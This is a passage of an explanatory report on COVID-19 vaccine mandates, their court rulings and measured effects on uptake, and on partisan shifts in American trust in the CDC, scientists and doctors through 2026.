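| Members of the military | Medical or religious exemption only | The Pentagon discharged more than 8,000 people; Congress forced it to drop the order in January 2023 |

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, issued the rule for large employers. According to *Ethical and Legal Debates on Vaccine Infodemics*, OSHA expected it to prevent more than 6,500 deaths and 250,000 hospitalizations in six months. Republican officials in more than two dozen states challenged the rule in court.

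### The Supreme Court's two rulings

On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court blocked the employer rule by 6-3 and allowed the health worker rule by 5-4. Both decisions depended on what Congress had authorized, so the Court did not decide whether mandates were wise or whether people have a right to refuse a vaccine.

In the employer case, *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor*, the majority reasoned that Congress had given OSHA power over dangers at work, not over public health. It noted that people could also catch the virus at home, at school or at a ballgame, and that a vaccination, unlike a hard hat, "cannot be undone at the end of the workday." It said a rule affecting so many people needed clear authorization from Congress. The three liberal justices replied that the law does not limit OSHA to dangers found only at work, and that many people spend their working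 day indoors in close contact with others.

In the health worker case, *Biden v. Missouri*, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the three liberals. Congress had told the health secretary to set conditions protecting patients in facilities that take federal money, and those facilities already had to control infections. A rule to keep staff from infecting patients fit the secretary's power much better than a rule for nearly every large company fit OSHA's.

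The states kept their own power to require vaccination. Some had already required it for health workers and state employees, while others had forbidden such requirements.

### The first state bans

Conservative states began banning vaccine requirements six months before Biden announced his. *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* (Brosi, Tung et al., 2026) lists 21 of the 48 contiguous states that adopted bans on proof-of-vaccination rules in 2021, the first on March 16. Governors imposed ten by executive order, and legislatures passed the other eleven. Most of the bans applied to government bodies and some also to private businesses, but states rarely enforced them.

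There was no national mandate yet, so these early bans were a response to talk of "vaccine passports" and to mandates in Democratic states. Some later laws went further. In November 2021 Florida required private employers that mandated vaccination to offer several exemptions, including for proof of past infection and for regular testing, with fines of up to $50,000 for firing a worker in violation of the law. Such laws protected workers from their employers' rules, but they also took a decision away from private companies, which Republicans more often defend against regulation.

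### Evidence that mandates increased vaccination

The best evidence for mandates comes from countries that required proof of vaccination to enter places such as restaurants. A team led by the economist Alexander Karaivanov (2022) estimated how many people got a first dose because of these rules in Canada, France, Italy and Germany. Zhu, Serhan and colleagues (2023), in *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, give the team's figures in a review of 16 studies. A separate study, *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake, health outcomes*, covers three of the same countries. Both studies calculated

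effect = actual share with a first dose − estimated share without the rule

In France, for example, 78.2% of people had received a first dose by the end of 2021. The second study estimated that the figure would have been 65.2% without the rule, a difference of 13.0 percentage points.

| Country | Karaivanov's team, to October 2021 | Second study, to December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 12 points | 9.7 points |
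| France | 8 points | 13.0 points |
| Canada | Up to 5 points | Not studied |
| Germany | 4.7 points | 6.2 points |

The two estimates for France differ partly because no one can observe the share of people who would have been vaccinated without the rule, and the studies estimated it differently. The second study also includes later extensions of the rules, such as to workplaces. Both still found increases in every country they examined. Twelve of the 16 studies that Zhu and colleagues reviewed linked these certificates to more vaccination or more willingness to get vaccinated. Russia was the exception in the opposite direction. Vaccinations slowed there in the two periods when the government introduced its certificates, and many people distrusted the digital system behind them.

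American mandates for particular jobs also seem to have worked, though the gains were smaller. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* found that state mandates raised the share of vaccinated health workers by about 3 to 6 points, from a starting level between 84% and 88%. Almost all of the increase came within four weeks of the announcement. A study described in *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission* found that mandates raised vaccination among nursing home staff by 5.4 points where workers had no testing option and by 2.2 points where they did.

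Some employers feared that a mandate would make too many workers quit. United Airlines required vaccination in August 2021, before the federal rule, and fired only about 200 of its 67,000 employees for refusing. In January 2022, when about 3,000 employees had COVID-19, its chief executive reported that no vaccinated employee was in the hospital. That reflects the protection the vaccines gave, but doesn't show how many employees would have got vaccinated without the mandate. Riley Acton and colleagues (2022) studied how college mandates affected surrounding communities by comparing counties whose colleges required vaccination with similar counties whose colleges did not. They estimated that the mandates reduced national COVID-19 deaths in fall 2021 by about 5%.

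City rules on restaurants, gyms and theaters were less successful. Pharmacy Times' *US vaccine mandates during COVID-19 did not raise vaccination rates* describes a study of nine American cities by the economist Elijah Neilson, who found no consistent increase in first doses or decrease in cases or deaths. New York City fired 1,430 of its workers for refusing vaccination, and more than 90% of restaurants there reported problems with customers, such as losing those who objected to the rule, according to the Mercatus Center's *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes*.

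### How compulsion can reduce willingness

A mandate can put people off in two ways. One is reactance, or resistance to being ordered. The other is lost goodwill, which economists call "crowding out." Someone who would have got vaccinated to protect their neighbors may feel that the law has taken away the chance to do so freely, or that the government doesn't trust them. The net effect on vaccination is then

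change = people who comply because of the penalty − people who would have agreed but now refuse

In *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, Schmelz and Bowles (2022) looked for a loss of goodwill in Germany by surveying the same 2,018 people in spring 2020, fall 2020 and May 2021. They asked whether people would agree to be vaccinated if it was voluntary, and whether they would agree if the government enforced it.

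| Share opposed | Spring 2020 | Fall 2020 | May 2021 | All three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If voluntary | 20.0% | 18.3% | 12.4% | 3.3% |
| If enforced | 29.3% | 42.6% | 31.6% | 16.5% |

Most opposition to voluntary vaccination was temporary. More than half of the people opposed to it in the fall of 2020 were willing to get vaccinated in May 2021. Opposition to enforced vaccination was much more stable. Three-quarters of the people who opposed enforcement in all three surveys had been willing to get vaccinated voluntarily in at least one of them. Those three-quarters made up about 12% of the panel, and an early mandate might have turned their temporary doubts into lasting opposition.

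Schmelz and Bowles concluded, however, that this drawback would have been small by late July 2021. Most willing people had been vaccinated by then. The survey suggests that under a mandate, about half of the undecided would have stayed undecided, and the rest would have split almost evenly, with slightly more turning against vaccination than in favor of it. But Schmelz and Bowles worried that a mandate could make vaccinated people less willing to accept later doses.

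The survey measured whether people would be "okay with" vaccination, so it cannot show how many would have got vaccinated under a mandate. German views may also differ from American ones, which were strongly divided by party.

In *The unintended consequences of COVID-19 vaccine policy*, Bardosh, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2022) made a broader case against mandates. They accepted that mandates probably raised vaccination somewhat, but argued that the gains were largest among people under 30, who were at little risk from the disease. The vaccines' protection against infection also faded within months, which weakened the argument that refusing a vaccine endangered others. And many American employers and colleges did not accept past infection in place of vaccination, although it also protected people well against severe illness. Conservative media covered this inconsistency widely, and Bardosh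 and colleagues think it increased distrust of the CDC and other health authorities.

These are serious objections to how governments and employers designed the mandates, especially once the Omicron variant was infecting many vaccinated people. But the evidence of lasting harm is thinner. Bardosh and colleagues present their account as hypotheses and rely partly on surveys and experiments about what people would do. One of these, *The potential impact of vaccine passports on inclination to accept COVID-19 vaccinations*, found that passports made undecided people in Britain less inclined to get vaccinated, but it did not establish whether anyone would actually have refused. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?* (Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung, 2023) reviewed the research on mandates, passports and payments and found little evidence that they backfire.

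### Comparing states with mandates and states with bans

The most cited American evidence of a backlash comes from Stephen Rains and Adam Richards (2024). They compared weekly COVID-19 vaccinations in 19 states in the two months before and after a mandate began, and found no significant change. CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say* points out that this comparison could not detect small effects. Rains and Richards then compared these states with 22 that had banned vaccine requirements. After adjustment, the states with mandates had lower uptake of boosters and of flu vaccines among both adults and children.

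The result for boosters and flu vaccines depends on one choice in the analysis. Rains and Richards controlled for each state's COVID-19 vaccination rate, which can mislead if mandates affect that rate. For example, two states might both have 70% of people vaccinated, but only one has a mandate. If the mandate persuaded some people, residents of that state were more reluctant to begin with, and they will probably take fewer boosters even if the mandate didn't annoy them. Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, reran the analysis without this control, and all three results changed direction.

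| Estimated difference in uptake, mandate states minus ban states | With the control | Without the control |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 boosters | −0.072 | +0.045 |
| Adult flu vaccines | −0.119 | +0.058 |
| Child flu vaccines | −0.179 | +0.079 |

The original finding is too fragile to support the claim that mandates discouraged people from getting other vaccines. But Fitzgerald does not conclude that mandates increased uptake of boosters and flu vaccines. States with mandates were mostly Democratic, and their residents were already more willing to get vaccinated, so neither version of the analysis isolates the effect of the mandates.

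Brosi and colleagues studied what happened when states banned mandates. They compared counties within 150 miles of the border of a state with a ban. Overall, bans had no significant effect on first doses. But where governors imposed bans by executive order, weekly first doses rose about 40% more than in nearby counties without a ban, mainly in places with more Trump voters. They argue that a ban reassured people that the choice was theirs, so they no longer needed to resist.

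This would be strong evidence of reactance if it held up, but there are two reasons to doubt it. Bans passed by legislatures removed the same threat but had no effect. Many of the executive orders also came in April and May 2021, while states were opening vaccination to all adults, which could account for some of the rise.

HealthDay's *State-Level COVID-19 Restrictions Helped Save Lives* reports that the economist Christopher Ruhm found fewer excess deaths in states with mask and vaccine mandates and more in states that prohibited them. Residents' own caution may explain part of this difference, as with the other state comparisons.

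### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who had to comply. The certificate rules in France and Italy applied to most adults, whereas most American state mandates applied only to groups such as health workers. If a mandate covers 5% of a state's residents and raises vaccination among them by 5 percentage points, the statewide rate rises by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 points, which Rains and Richards could not have detected. A study of only the covered workers would find the full 5-point increase.

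Timing mattered as well. Only 53.8% of people in France had received a first dose when the government announced its rule, so many of the rest were probably willing but in no hurry. Neilson thinks the American cities acted too late, when most unvaccinated people were firmly opposed. People could also avoid a city's rule by eating in the next town. Puerto Rico's mandates of July and August 2021 covered the whole island, and by late September it had the highest vaccination rate of any US jurisdiction, according to *Effectiveness estimates of three COVID-19 vaccines based on observational data*. Puerto Rico's main parties are divided over statehood rather than along national party lines, which may also have helped.

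A heavier penalty gets more people to comply but probably causes more resentment. A worker who can take a weekly test instead can refuse the vaccine and keep the job, and the nursing home figures suggest that this option cut the gain in vaccination by more than half. *More Convergence on Coercion*, a 2026 commentary, notes that governments in Australia, Europe and Asia often refused or dropped such alternatives, so unvaccinated people were shut out of public places altogether.

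The studies also measured different outcomes. A mandate could quickly increase first doses and still reduce trust for years, and a study that tracked vaccinations for eight weeks would miss the loss of trust. The evidence suggests that broad or job-related mandates usually increased vaccination in the short run. It is much less certain whether they widened the partisan gap. Republicans were already less willing to get vaccinated in the summer of 2020, so mandates did not create the gap, but they gave vaccinated Republicans a reason to side with people who had refused.

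### State laws since the pandemic

Opposition to COVID-19 mandates has carried over into laws about other vaccines. CIDRAP's *COVID fueled surge in state vaccine legislation, research suggests* describes a study of state bills in which nearly one in ten of those classed as antivaccine became law. The study attributes the increase in vaccine legislation partly to Republican legislators responding to voters who value medical freedom and parental rights.

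Idaho has one of the broadest laws against vaccine mandates. Its Medical Freedom Act generally forbids businesses and governments from requiring a vaccine or other medical treatment as a condition of employment, entry or service. Governor Brad Little signed it in April 2025 after vetoing an earlier version. In January 2025, West Virginia's governor ordered the state to accept religious objections to school vaccine requirements, which led to a series of lawsuits.

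Florida has attempted the most prominent change. In September 2025 its surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced with Governor Ron DeSantis that the state would try to end every vaccine mandate, including those for schoolchildren. The policy had not changed by early August 2026, according to WFSU's *Florida's surgeon general sought to repeal vaccine mandates. What's the status?* (2026). Later that month the health department proposed dropping four vaccines from the requirements for school: hepatitis B, chickenpox, Hib (which prevents a form of meningitis) and pneumococcal disease (Sheridan 2026, *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*). The department had added these four by regulation, but only the legislature can remove others, including those for measles and polio, because state law requires them. CBS News' *Florida continues push to repeal four required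 vaccines for public, private schools* reports that the proposal would also let parents claim exemptions for moral and ethical beliefs, not only religious ones.

In October, opponents including the Florida Academy of Family Physicians challenged the proposal in the state's administrative court. They argue that the department skipped required steps and exceeded its authority (Sexton, *Proposed school, daycare vaccine changes challenged in administrative court*, 2026). A judge agreed to hear the case quickly, on December 14–18, 2026 (WUSF, *Hearing for physicians' challenge to end vaccine requirements set for Dec. 14-18*, 2026). That leaves DeSantis a chance to finish the change before he leaves office on January 5. As of early December, Florida schools still require all four vaccines.

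## Trust in public health agencies

In April 2020, Americans trusted the CDC more than any other government body to handle the pandemic. The COVID States Project found that 88% trusted it at least somewhat, compared with 93% for scientists and 96% for doctors and hospitals. In September 2026, only 26% of Americans told Gallup that the CDC was doing an excellent or good job, the lowest figure on record, and Republicans rated it higher than Democrats did.

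### Trust in the CDC by party

Republicans lost trust in the CDC first. In early 2020, 90% of them trusted it, according to KFF. By that September, only about 60% trusted it for information on the virus. Adkins (2026), in *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*, reports that the share of Republicans giving the agency a good rating in Gallup's polls fell from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021. Gallup has no figure for 2020, and Biden had replaced Trump by the 2021 survey, so this drop partly reflects the change of president. But the 2020 polling shows that the decline began while Trump was still in office.

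Democrats' trust stayed high until Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr. his health secretary. The table shows the change in Gallup's ratings, KFF's polls and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026). A negative gap means Republicans viewed the agency more favorably.

| View of the CDC | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
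| Doing an excellent or good job (Gallup) | 2024 | 65% | 19% | 46 points |
| Doing an excellent or good job (Gallup) | September 2026 | 20% | 32% | −12 points |
| Trusted for vaccine information (KFF) | September 2023 | 88% | About 40% | About 48 points |
| Trusted for vaccine information (KFF) | January 2026 | 55% | 43% | 12 points |
| Trusted for health recommendations (Harvard) | Spring 2025 | 92% | 63% | 29 points |
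| Trusted for health recommendations (Harvard) | Spring 2026 | 34% | 67% | −33 points |

The levels differ because the pollsters asked different questions. Harvard's figure includes people who trusted the CDC's advice only "somewhat," while Gallup asked people to grade the agency's performance. Gallup asked only about 600 people in 2026, so its 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points. Republicans very likely rated the CDC higher than Democrats did, but how much higher is uncertain. In July, KFF (2026) described trust in the CDC as similar in the two parties. But Democrats' trust fell by at least 33 points in all three series.

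Distrust now depends heavily on who runs the agency. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark divide Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies* (2026) shows that confidence in the CDC fell from 76% in February 2024 to 67% in February 2025, only a few weeks into the new administration. It fell again in December 2025, the month the CDC stopped recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns. The first drop looks like a reaction to the new leaders, and the second may be a reaction to what they did. By February 2026, 67% of Americans had confidence in career scientists at the federal health agencies, but only 43% had confidence in the agencies' leaders.

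The new leaders have not won back many Republicans. KFF found in April 2025 that Republicans' trust in the CDC on vaccines had risen by about 10 points since 2023, but most of that gain was gone by January 2026. Republicans' rating of the CDC in Gallup's polls is still less than half of what it was in 2019. In August 2026 a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 61% of Americans confident in the CDC, down from 72% in September 2024. Kennedy told a reporter in the same month as the survey that "we are actually restoring faith in the public health agencies."

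In PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*, Brian Castrucci, whose de Beaumont Foundation cosponsored the Harvard poll, says it remains to be seen whether Republican support will drop under another Democratic president. State and local health departments have also lost trust, although Kennedy does not run them. Over one year, the Harvard poll found that trust fell from 80% to 66% for state departments and from 82% to 70% for local ones.

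### Trust in scientists and doctors

Trust in scientists fell less than trust in the CDC, and Democrats have kept their trust in scientists. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (January 2026) reports that 77% of adults were at least fairly confident that scientists serve the public's interest, down from 87% in April 2020. The low point was 73% in 2023, according to Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024). Among Republicans, confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has changed little since. It is now 65%, compared with 90% among Democrats.

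Some of this decline had little to do with science. Confidence in all eight groups Pew asked about, including journalists, business leaders and the military, fell between 2020 and 2023. Americans have also become more skeptical of federal information on other subjects. KSL's *As midterms approach, new poll finds that few Americans trust campaigns* describes a 2026 AP-NORC poll in which most people had little or no trust in what the government tells them about elections, foreign affairs or the environment.

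*Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) reports that trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, with declines in every demographic group examined. The data come from 24 rounds of the COVID States Project's online survey, with 443,455 different respondents.

These percentages cover only people who trusted doctors and hospitals "a lot." In the middle of 2023, 42% of respondents chose "a lot" and another 47% chose "some." The total of 89% was not far below the 96% of April 2020. Similarly, 87% of Americans in an August 2026 Annenberg survey were confident that their own doctor or other provider gives trustworthy health information. Trust in doctors evidently weakened, but few people lost it altogether.

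A change in the survey question may also explain part of the fall. Until August 2022 the question was whether doctors and hospitals would do the right thing to handle the outbreak, and afterward it was whether they would "do what is right" in general. Perlis and colleagues put both versions to 4,001 people and found that the answers were strongly correlated (0.76). The new wording could still have lowered reported trust, because the answers could be strongly correlated even if everyone gave a lower answer to the second version.

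Party explains little of the decline in trust in doctors and hospitals. Raw counts from the 2023 surveys imply that about 51% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans trusted them a lot. The gap had widened from 3 points in April 2020, but trust had dropped steeply among both. Of the 200 answers people with low trust gave when asked for their reasons, 35% were about money coming before patients and 27.5% were about poor or negligent care. Only 13.5% mentioned outside influences and agendas.

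People with low trust were less likely to be vaccinated against COVID-19, and their low trust may have been one reason. After adjustment for demographic differences, people who trusted doctors and hospitals a lot had about five times the odds of being vaccinated as people who did not trust them at all. Adjusting for party as well made little difference to this ratio.

In December 2025, when a reporter asked FDA head Marty Makary about falling trust in his agency, he cited this study, implying that the whole medical profession had the same problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center replied that trust in doctors had been fairly flat since 2023, both in its own surveys and in those that Perlis and colleagues used. The 2025 fall in trust in federal agencies was therefore separate from the fall in trust in doctors.

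### Political attacks and officials' own mistakes

One explanation for the loss of trust is political attacks and misinformation. Trump contradicted his health officials through much of 2020, and that September his health department's chief spokesman, Michael Caputo, accused CDC scientists of "sedition." The best evidence for this explanation is that Democrats and Republicans reacted so differently to the same changes in official advice. In 2023, 88% of Democrats still trusted the CDC on vaccines.

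The other explanation is that officials earned some of the distrust. They reversed their advice on masks, and many health professionals endorsed the protests of June 2020 after opposing other gatherings. Officials also overstated what the vaccines could do. In March 2021 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said on television that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus." Her agency qualified the claim within days, and by that summer many vaccinated people were catching the Delta variant.

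Anthony Fauci's estimates of herd immunity did more specific damage. Herd immunity is the point at which so many people are immune that an outbreak shrinks without other measures. The simplest formula for it is

share who must be immune = 1 − 1/R₀

R₀ is the number of people an infected person would infect if nobody were immune. Herd immunity requires 60% of people to be immune if R₀ is 2.5, and 80% if it is 5. Estimates of R₀ varied, so Fauci had good scientific grounds for changing his figure for the herd immunity threshold. But in December 2020 he told *The New York Times* that polls had also guided him. When only about half of Americans said they would take a vaccine, he had put the threshold at 70% to 75%. When more became willing, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit," and moved to 80% or 85%.

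Fauci presumably feared that a high estimate of the herd immunity threshold would discourage people. But anyone who read the interview had reason to wonder which of his other statements he had adjusted to influence the public. The formula for the threshold also assumes that immunity prevents infection and lasts, which turned out to be wrong for this virus.

The two explanations, officials' mistakes and misinformation, are compatible. When an official makes a mistake, hostile politicians have something true to repeat, and people who already distrust the agency will remember the mistake longer. Mistakes alone cannot explain why the two parties reacted differently, and people who had followed the advice closely also had complaints that misinformation alone cannot explain.

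Floyd Zhang's 2023 experiment measured the effect of one avoidable choice, *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden. Among the roughly 4,260 Americans in the study, Trump supporters who saw the endorsement trusted the journal less and became somewhat less trusting of American scientists in general. The endorsement had no detectable effect on participants' opinions of Biden or Trump. *Nature*'s editors responded that they would still endorse candidates when the occasion demanded it. The experiment measured only immediate reactions, and people may trust a journal and a government agency for different reasons.

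### The dispute over the virus's origin

Some scientists dismissed the possibility of a laboratory accident before they had the evidence to do so. In February 2020, 27 of them published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak organized the letter, which did not mention that his organization, EcoHealth Alliance, had passed federal research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The journal added a disclosure in June 2021.

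In March 2020 five scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible." Messages made public in 2023 showed that in early February the lead author, Kristian Andersen, had privately considered a laboratory escape likely. Andersen said that further evidence had changed his mind. Scientists should change their minds when the evidence changes, but the article gave readers little sense of how open the question had recently been. Until May 2021, Facebook removed posts that called the virus man-made.

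Many virologists still think the virus spread from animals, because the first known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wild mammals. However, nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied related viruses. In January 2025, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence. That June, a World Health Organization expert panel concluded that the available evidence favored an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the necessary data.

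The early dismissals of a laboratory origin were more certain than the evidence justified, and this would have harmed scientists' credibility even if a natural origin were later proved. In April 2025 the Trump administration made the same mistake in the other direction when it replaced the government's main COVID-19 website with a page that presented a laboratory origin as fact.

### *In Covid's Wake* and its critics

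*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, makes the fullest case that experts and officials failed. Macedo and Lee describe themselves as coming from the political left, which made the book harder for liberal readers to dismiss. Their argument starts in 2019, when the World Health Organization reviewed measures against pandemic influenza, found weak evidence for most of them, and advised against quarantining people who had only been exposed. They argue that governments abandoned this caution within weeks in early 2020, after China's lockdown appeared to work, and never seriously weighed the harm their measures could do.

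Macedo and Lee quote Collins, the former NIH director, who conceded in 2023 that health officials had attached "infinite value" to stopping the disease and none to the disruption of people's lives. They also argue that experts should have answered dissent instead of treating it as a danger, as Collins did when he asked for a "devastating" rebuttal of the Great Barrington Declaration. Democratic states kept their stay-at-home orders much longer than Republican ones, but Macedo and Lee found no clear difference in COVID-19 death rates between the two groups until vaccines arrived.

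Critics of the book, many of them in public health, objected most to this comparison. New York and New Jersey had severe outbreaks before anyone knew how to treat the disease, so their early deaths raise the average for Democratic states regardless of what their later policies achieved. People also stayed home voluntarily in states without orders. A study of counties found much higher death rates in Republican areas with loose mask rules in the winter of 2020–21, but it could not show that the rules caused the difference.

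Critics also argued that plans for influenza were a poor guide to a new virus that people could spread before they had symptoms, and that the book judged decisions made in March 2020 by what became known later. Some thought it was too easy on Trump and on the people who spread false claims. The dissenters were hardly silenced, since the three people who wrote the declaration met the health secretary the day after they signed it.

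Macedo and Lee are most convincing when they criticize how the measures were debated. Officials could have said openly that a closure would cause harm and that they were guessing at its benefits. But the book mainly evaluates policy and does not measure trust, so it cannot show how much of the decline in trust these failures caused.

### New limits on health officials' powers

Distrust soon led states to weaken public health powers by law. At least 26 had done so permanently by September 2021, according to Kaiser Health News. At least 16 had limited officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation. In Ohio the Republican legislature gave itself the power to cancel health orders, overriding a veto by Governor Mike DeWine, also a Republican. Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution in May 2021 so that a governor's emergency declaration lapses after 21 days unless the legislature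 extends it.

Supporters of these laws had a reasonable point, because governors had ruled by emergency order for months without a vote. But an outbreak can double in size while a legislature is waiting to meet. Because the laws are permanent, they also limit the response to diseases much deadlier than COVID-19. Only another constitutional amendment can remove Pennsylvania's limit.

Many health officials left their jobs during the same months. Julie Ward and colleagues (2022) found that 57% of the local health departments they surveyed had experienced harassment between March 2020 and January 2021. They also counted 222 departures of public health officials nationwide, more than a third of them after harassment. Ohio's health director, Amy Acton, resigned in June 2020 after protesters, some of them armed, gathered outside her house. The hostility continued after the emergency ended. On August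 8, 2025, a man who blamed a COVID-19 vaccine for his health problems fired hundreds of shots at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta and killed a police officer.

### Federal health policy since 2025

Kennedy has presented his changes to vaccine policy as a way to regain public trust. In June 2025 he dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who advise the CDC on who should get which vaccines. He said conflicts of interest had compromised the committee. Several of the new members he appointed had criticized COVID-19 vaccines.

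In August 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. canceled 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines of Operation Warp Speed used the same technology. Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. Many vaccine researchers replied that no other technology could produce a vaccine against a new virus as quickly.

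The agencies' leadership has also been unstable. The White House fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, in August 2025, about four weeks after the Senate confirmed her, and the chief medical officer, Debra Houry, resigned. The CDC got its next Senate-confirmed director a year later. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026, and Trump later nominated Heidi Overton, a White House adviser, to replace him.

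The largest change for families is in the childhood vaccine schedule. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the CDC cut the number of diseases for which it recommends routine vaccination from 17 to 11. It now advises parents to discuss the flu and COVID-19 vaccines with a doctor. Kennedy predicted the changes would "rebuild trust in public health." Among people who had heard about the change, KFF found that 53% trusted the health agencies less because of it and 14% trusted them more. About half of the Republicans in this group said the change made no difference to their trust.

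On August 10, 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for more changes, including splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella shot into three vaccines given at separate visits, according to KFF. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) reports that by October, federal policy had shifted toward fewer routine vaccinations and more individual choice, school exemptions were rising, and measles had returned on a large scale. These trends began before 2025, so the new policy cannot be their only cause.

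Medical societies and states now publish their own advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics still recommends hepatitis B vaccination for every newborn, and it joined other medical groups in suing over the federal changes. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in September 2025 to issue joint vaccine recommendations, and a group of mostly Democratic northeastern states did something similar. People who distrust Kennedy now have other sources of advice, but official advice can also depend on which party governs a state.

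More people seem inclined to follow the pediatricians than the CDC. In a February 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 42% said they would accept the pediatricians' advice on hepatitis B vaccination if the two disagreed, and 11% said they would accept the CDC's. Another 32% were unsure, and 16% would accept neither. Most families with private insurance can still choose the older schedule at no charge, because the insurers' main trade association promised to cover every vaccine on the September 2025 list until the end of 2026.

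## Why the parties split

Republicans and Democrats split over six pandemic issues, which differed in who bore the burden, whether officials changed their advice and whether anyone was forced to comply. Comparing these issues is a first test of what caused the split. In the table, the "first divergent cue" is the first prominent message from one party's leaders or media that went against official advice. Gaps are differences between Republicans and Democrats in opinion or reported behavior, except for hydroxychloroquine, where the figures compare new prescriptions per 100,000 people in the most and least Republican counties.

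| Case | Starting gap | Later gap | Weeks between | First divergent cue | Who bore the cost | Did officials reverse themselves? | Compulsion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay-at-home orders | 21 points (April 2020) | 33 points (May 2020) | 4 | Trump's calls in March to reopen early | Workers who lost jobs or could not work from home | No major reversal | Yes |
| Masks | 23 points (April 2020) | 32 points (late June 2020) | About 10 | Trump's remark on April 3 that he would not wear one | Nearly everyone, slightly | Yes, in April 2020 | Yes, in most states |
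| Hydroxychloroquine | 25 fewer (April 2020) | 42 more (June–December 2020) | About 22 | Fox News and Trump in March 2020 | Patients who took it without benefit | Yes, in June 2020 | No |
| Schools | 9 points (March 2020) | 49 points (May–June 2020) | About 10 | Trump's pressure that spring to reopen | Children, especially in poor districts | Partly, in March 2021 | Yes |
| Vaccination | 41 points (August 2020) | 40 points (early 2021) | About 25 | None clear before the gap appeared | People who had side effects | Partly, in March 2021 | Not until 2021 |
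| Vaccine mandates | No earlier figure | About 50 points (September 2021) | – | State bans from March 2021 | Workers who refused | Yes, Biden had opposed mandates | Yes |

The two school figures exaggerate the change because they come from different questions, one about closing schools and one about parents' wishes for the fall.

The parties could split over a measure even when nobody was forced to follow it. They split over hydroxychloroquine, which nobody had to take, and Republicans were already less willing than Democrats to get vaccinated a year before Biden announced his mandates. A split also didn't require officials to reverse themselves, since the partisan gap over stay-at-home orders grew by 12 points in four weeks without a reversal. The parties split over masks too, although wearing one was only a small burden.

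A Republican cue came before or during every split except the one over vaccination. Trump promoted the vaccine, but many of his supporters did not want it. An earlier cue may have mattered there, because people who had heard since March that the virus was not very dangerous had less reason to want a vaccine. *Political Identity Over Personal Impact* cites a CNBC/Change Research poll from May 2020 in which 97% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were significantly worried about the virus. That difference could have contributed to all six disputes, so they are not six independent tests of whether cues cause splits. Stronger evidence has to come from experiments that vary the cue, or from events that changed what only some people heard.

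### An experiment in seven countries

*Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole et al., 2022) describes an experiment with 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. In August 2020, each person read one of two plans for managing the pandemic. One put public health first, with severe restrictions and an 18-month lockdown. The other put economic recovery first, with fewer restrictions and a six-month lockdown.

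The researchers randomly attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or nonpartisan experts. The American version named Trump and Biden, according to CU Boulder's *When it comes to managing COVID, people place party over policy*. People rated the plan from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). The averages below leave out people who sided with neither camp.

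| Who proposed the plan | Average support |
|---|---|
| Politicians from the person's own side | 1.00 |
| Nonpartisan experts | 0.99 |
| A coalition of both sides | 0.93 |
| Politicians from the other side | 0.66 |

Experts did no better than a person's own politicians. Their advantage was that neither side marked the plan down. To measure how far the politicians' names divided people, the researchers estimated

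cue effect = (liberals' support when liberals proposed the plan − their support when conservatives did) + (conservatives' support when conservatives proposed it − their support when liberals did)

The cue effect would be zero if names made no difference. It is (1.05 − 0.66) + (0.93 − 0.66) = 0.66 in the raw averages and 0.63 in the statistical model, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.80. Cues divided people, but each side's support dropped by only about a third of a point on a scale six points wide, and on average both sides still supported their opponents' plans.

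The content of the plan affected support more than who backed it. Average support was 1.26 for the public health plan and 0.49 for the economic one, and this difference accounted for about ten times as much of the variation in support as the cue effect did. The August results do not support the claim that Leaf Van Boven, the senior author, made to CU Boulder that people respond much more to who backs a policy than to what it contains.

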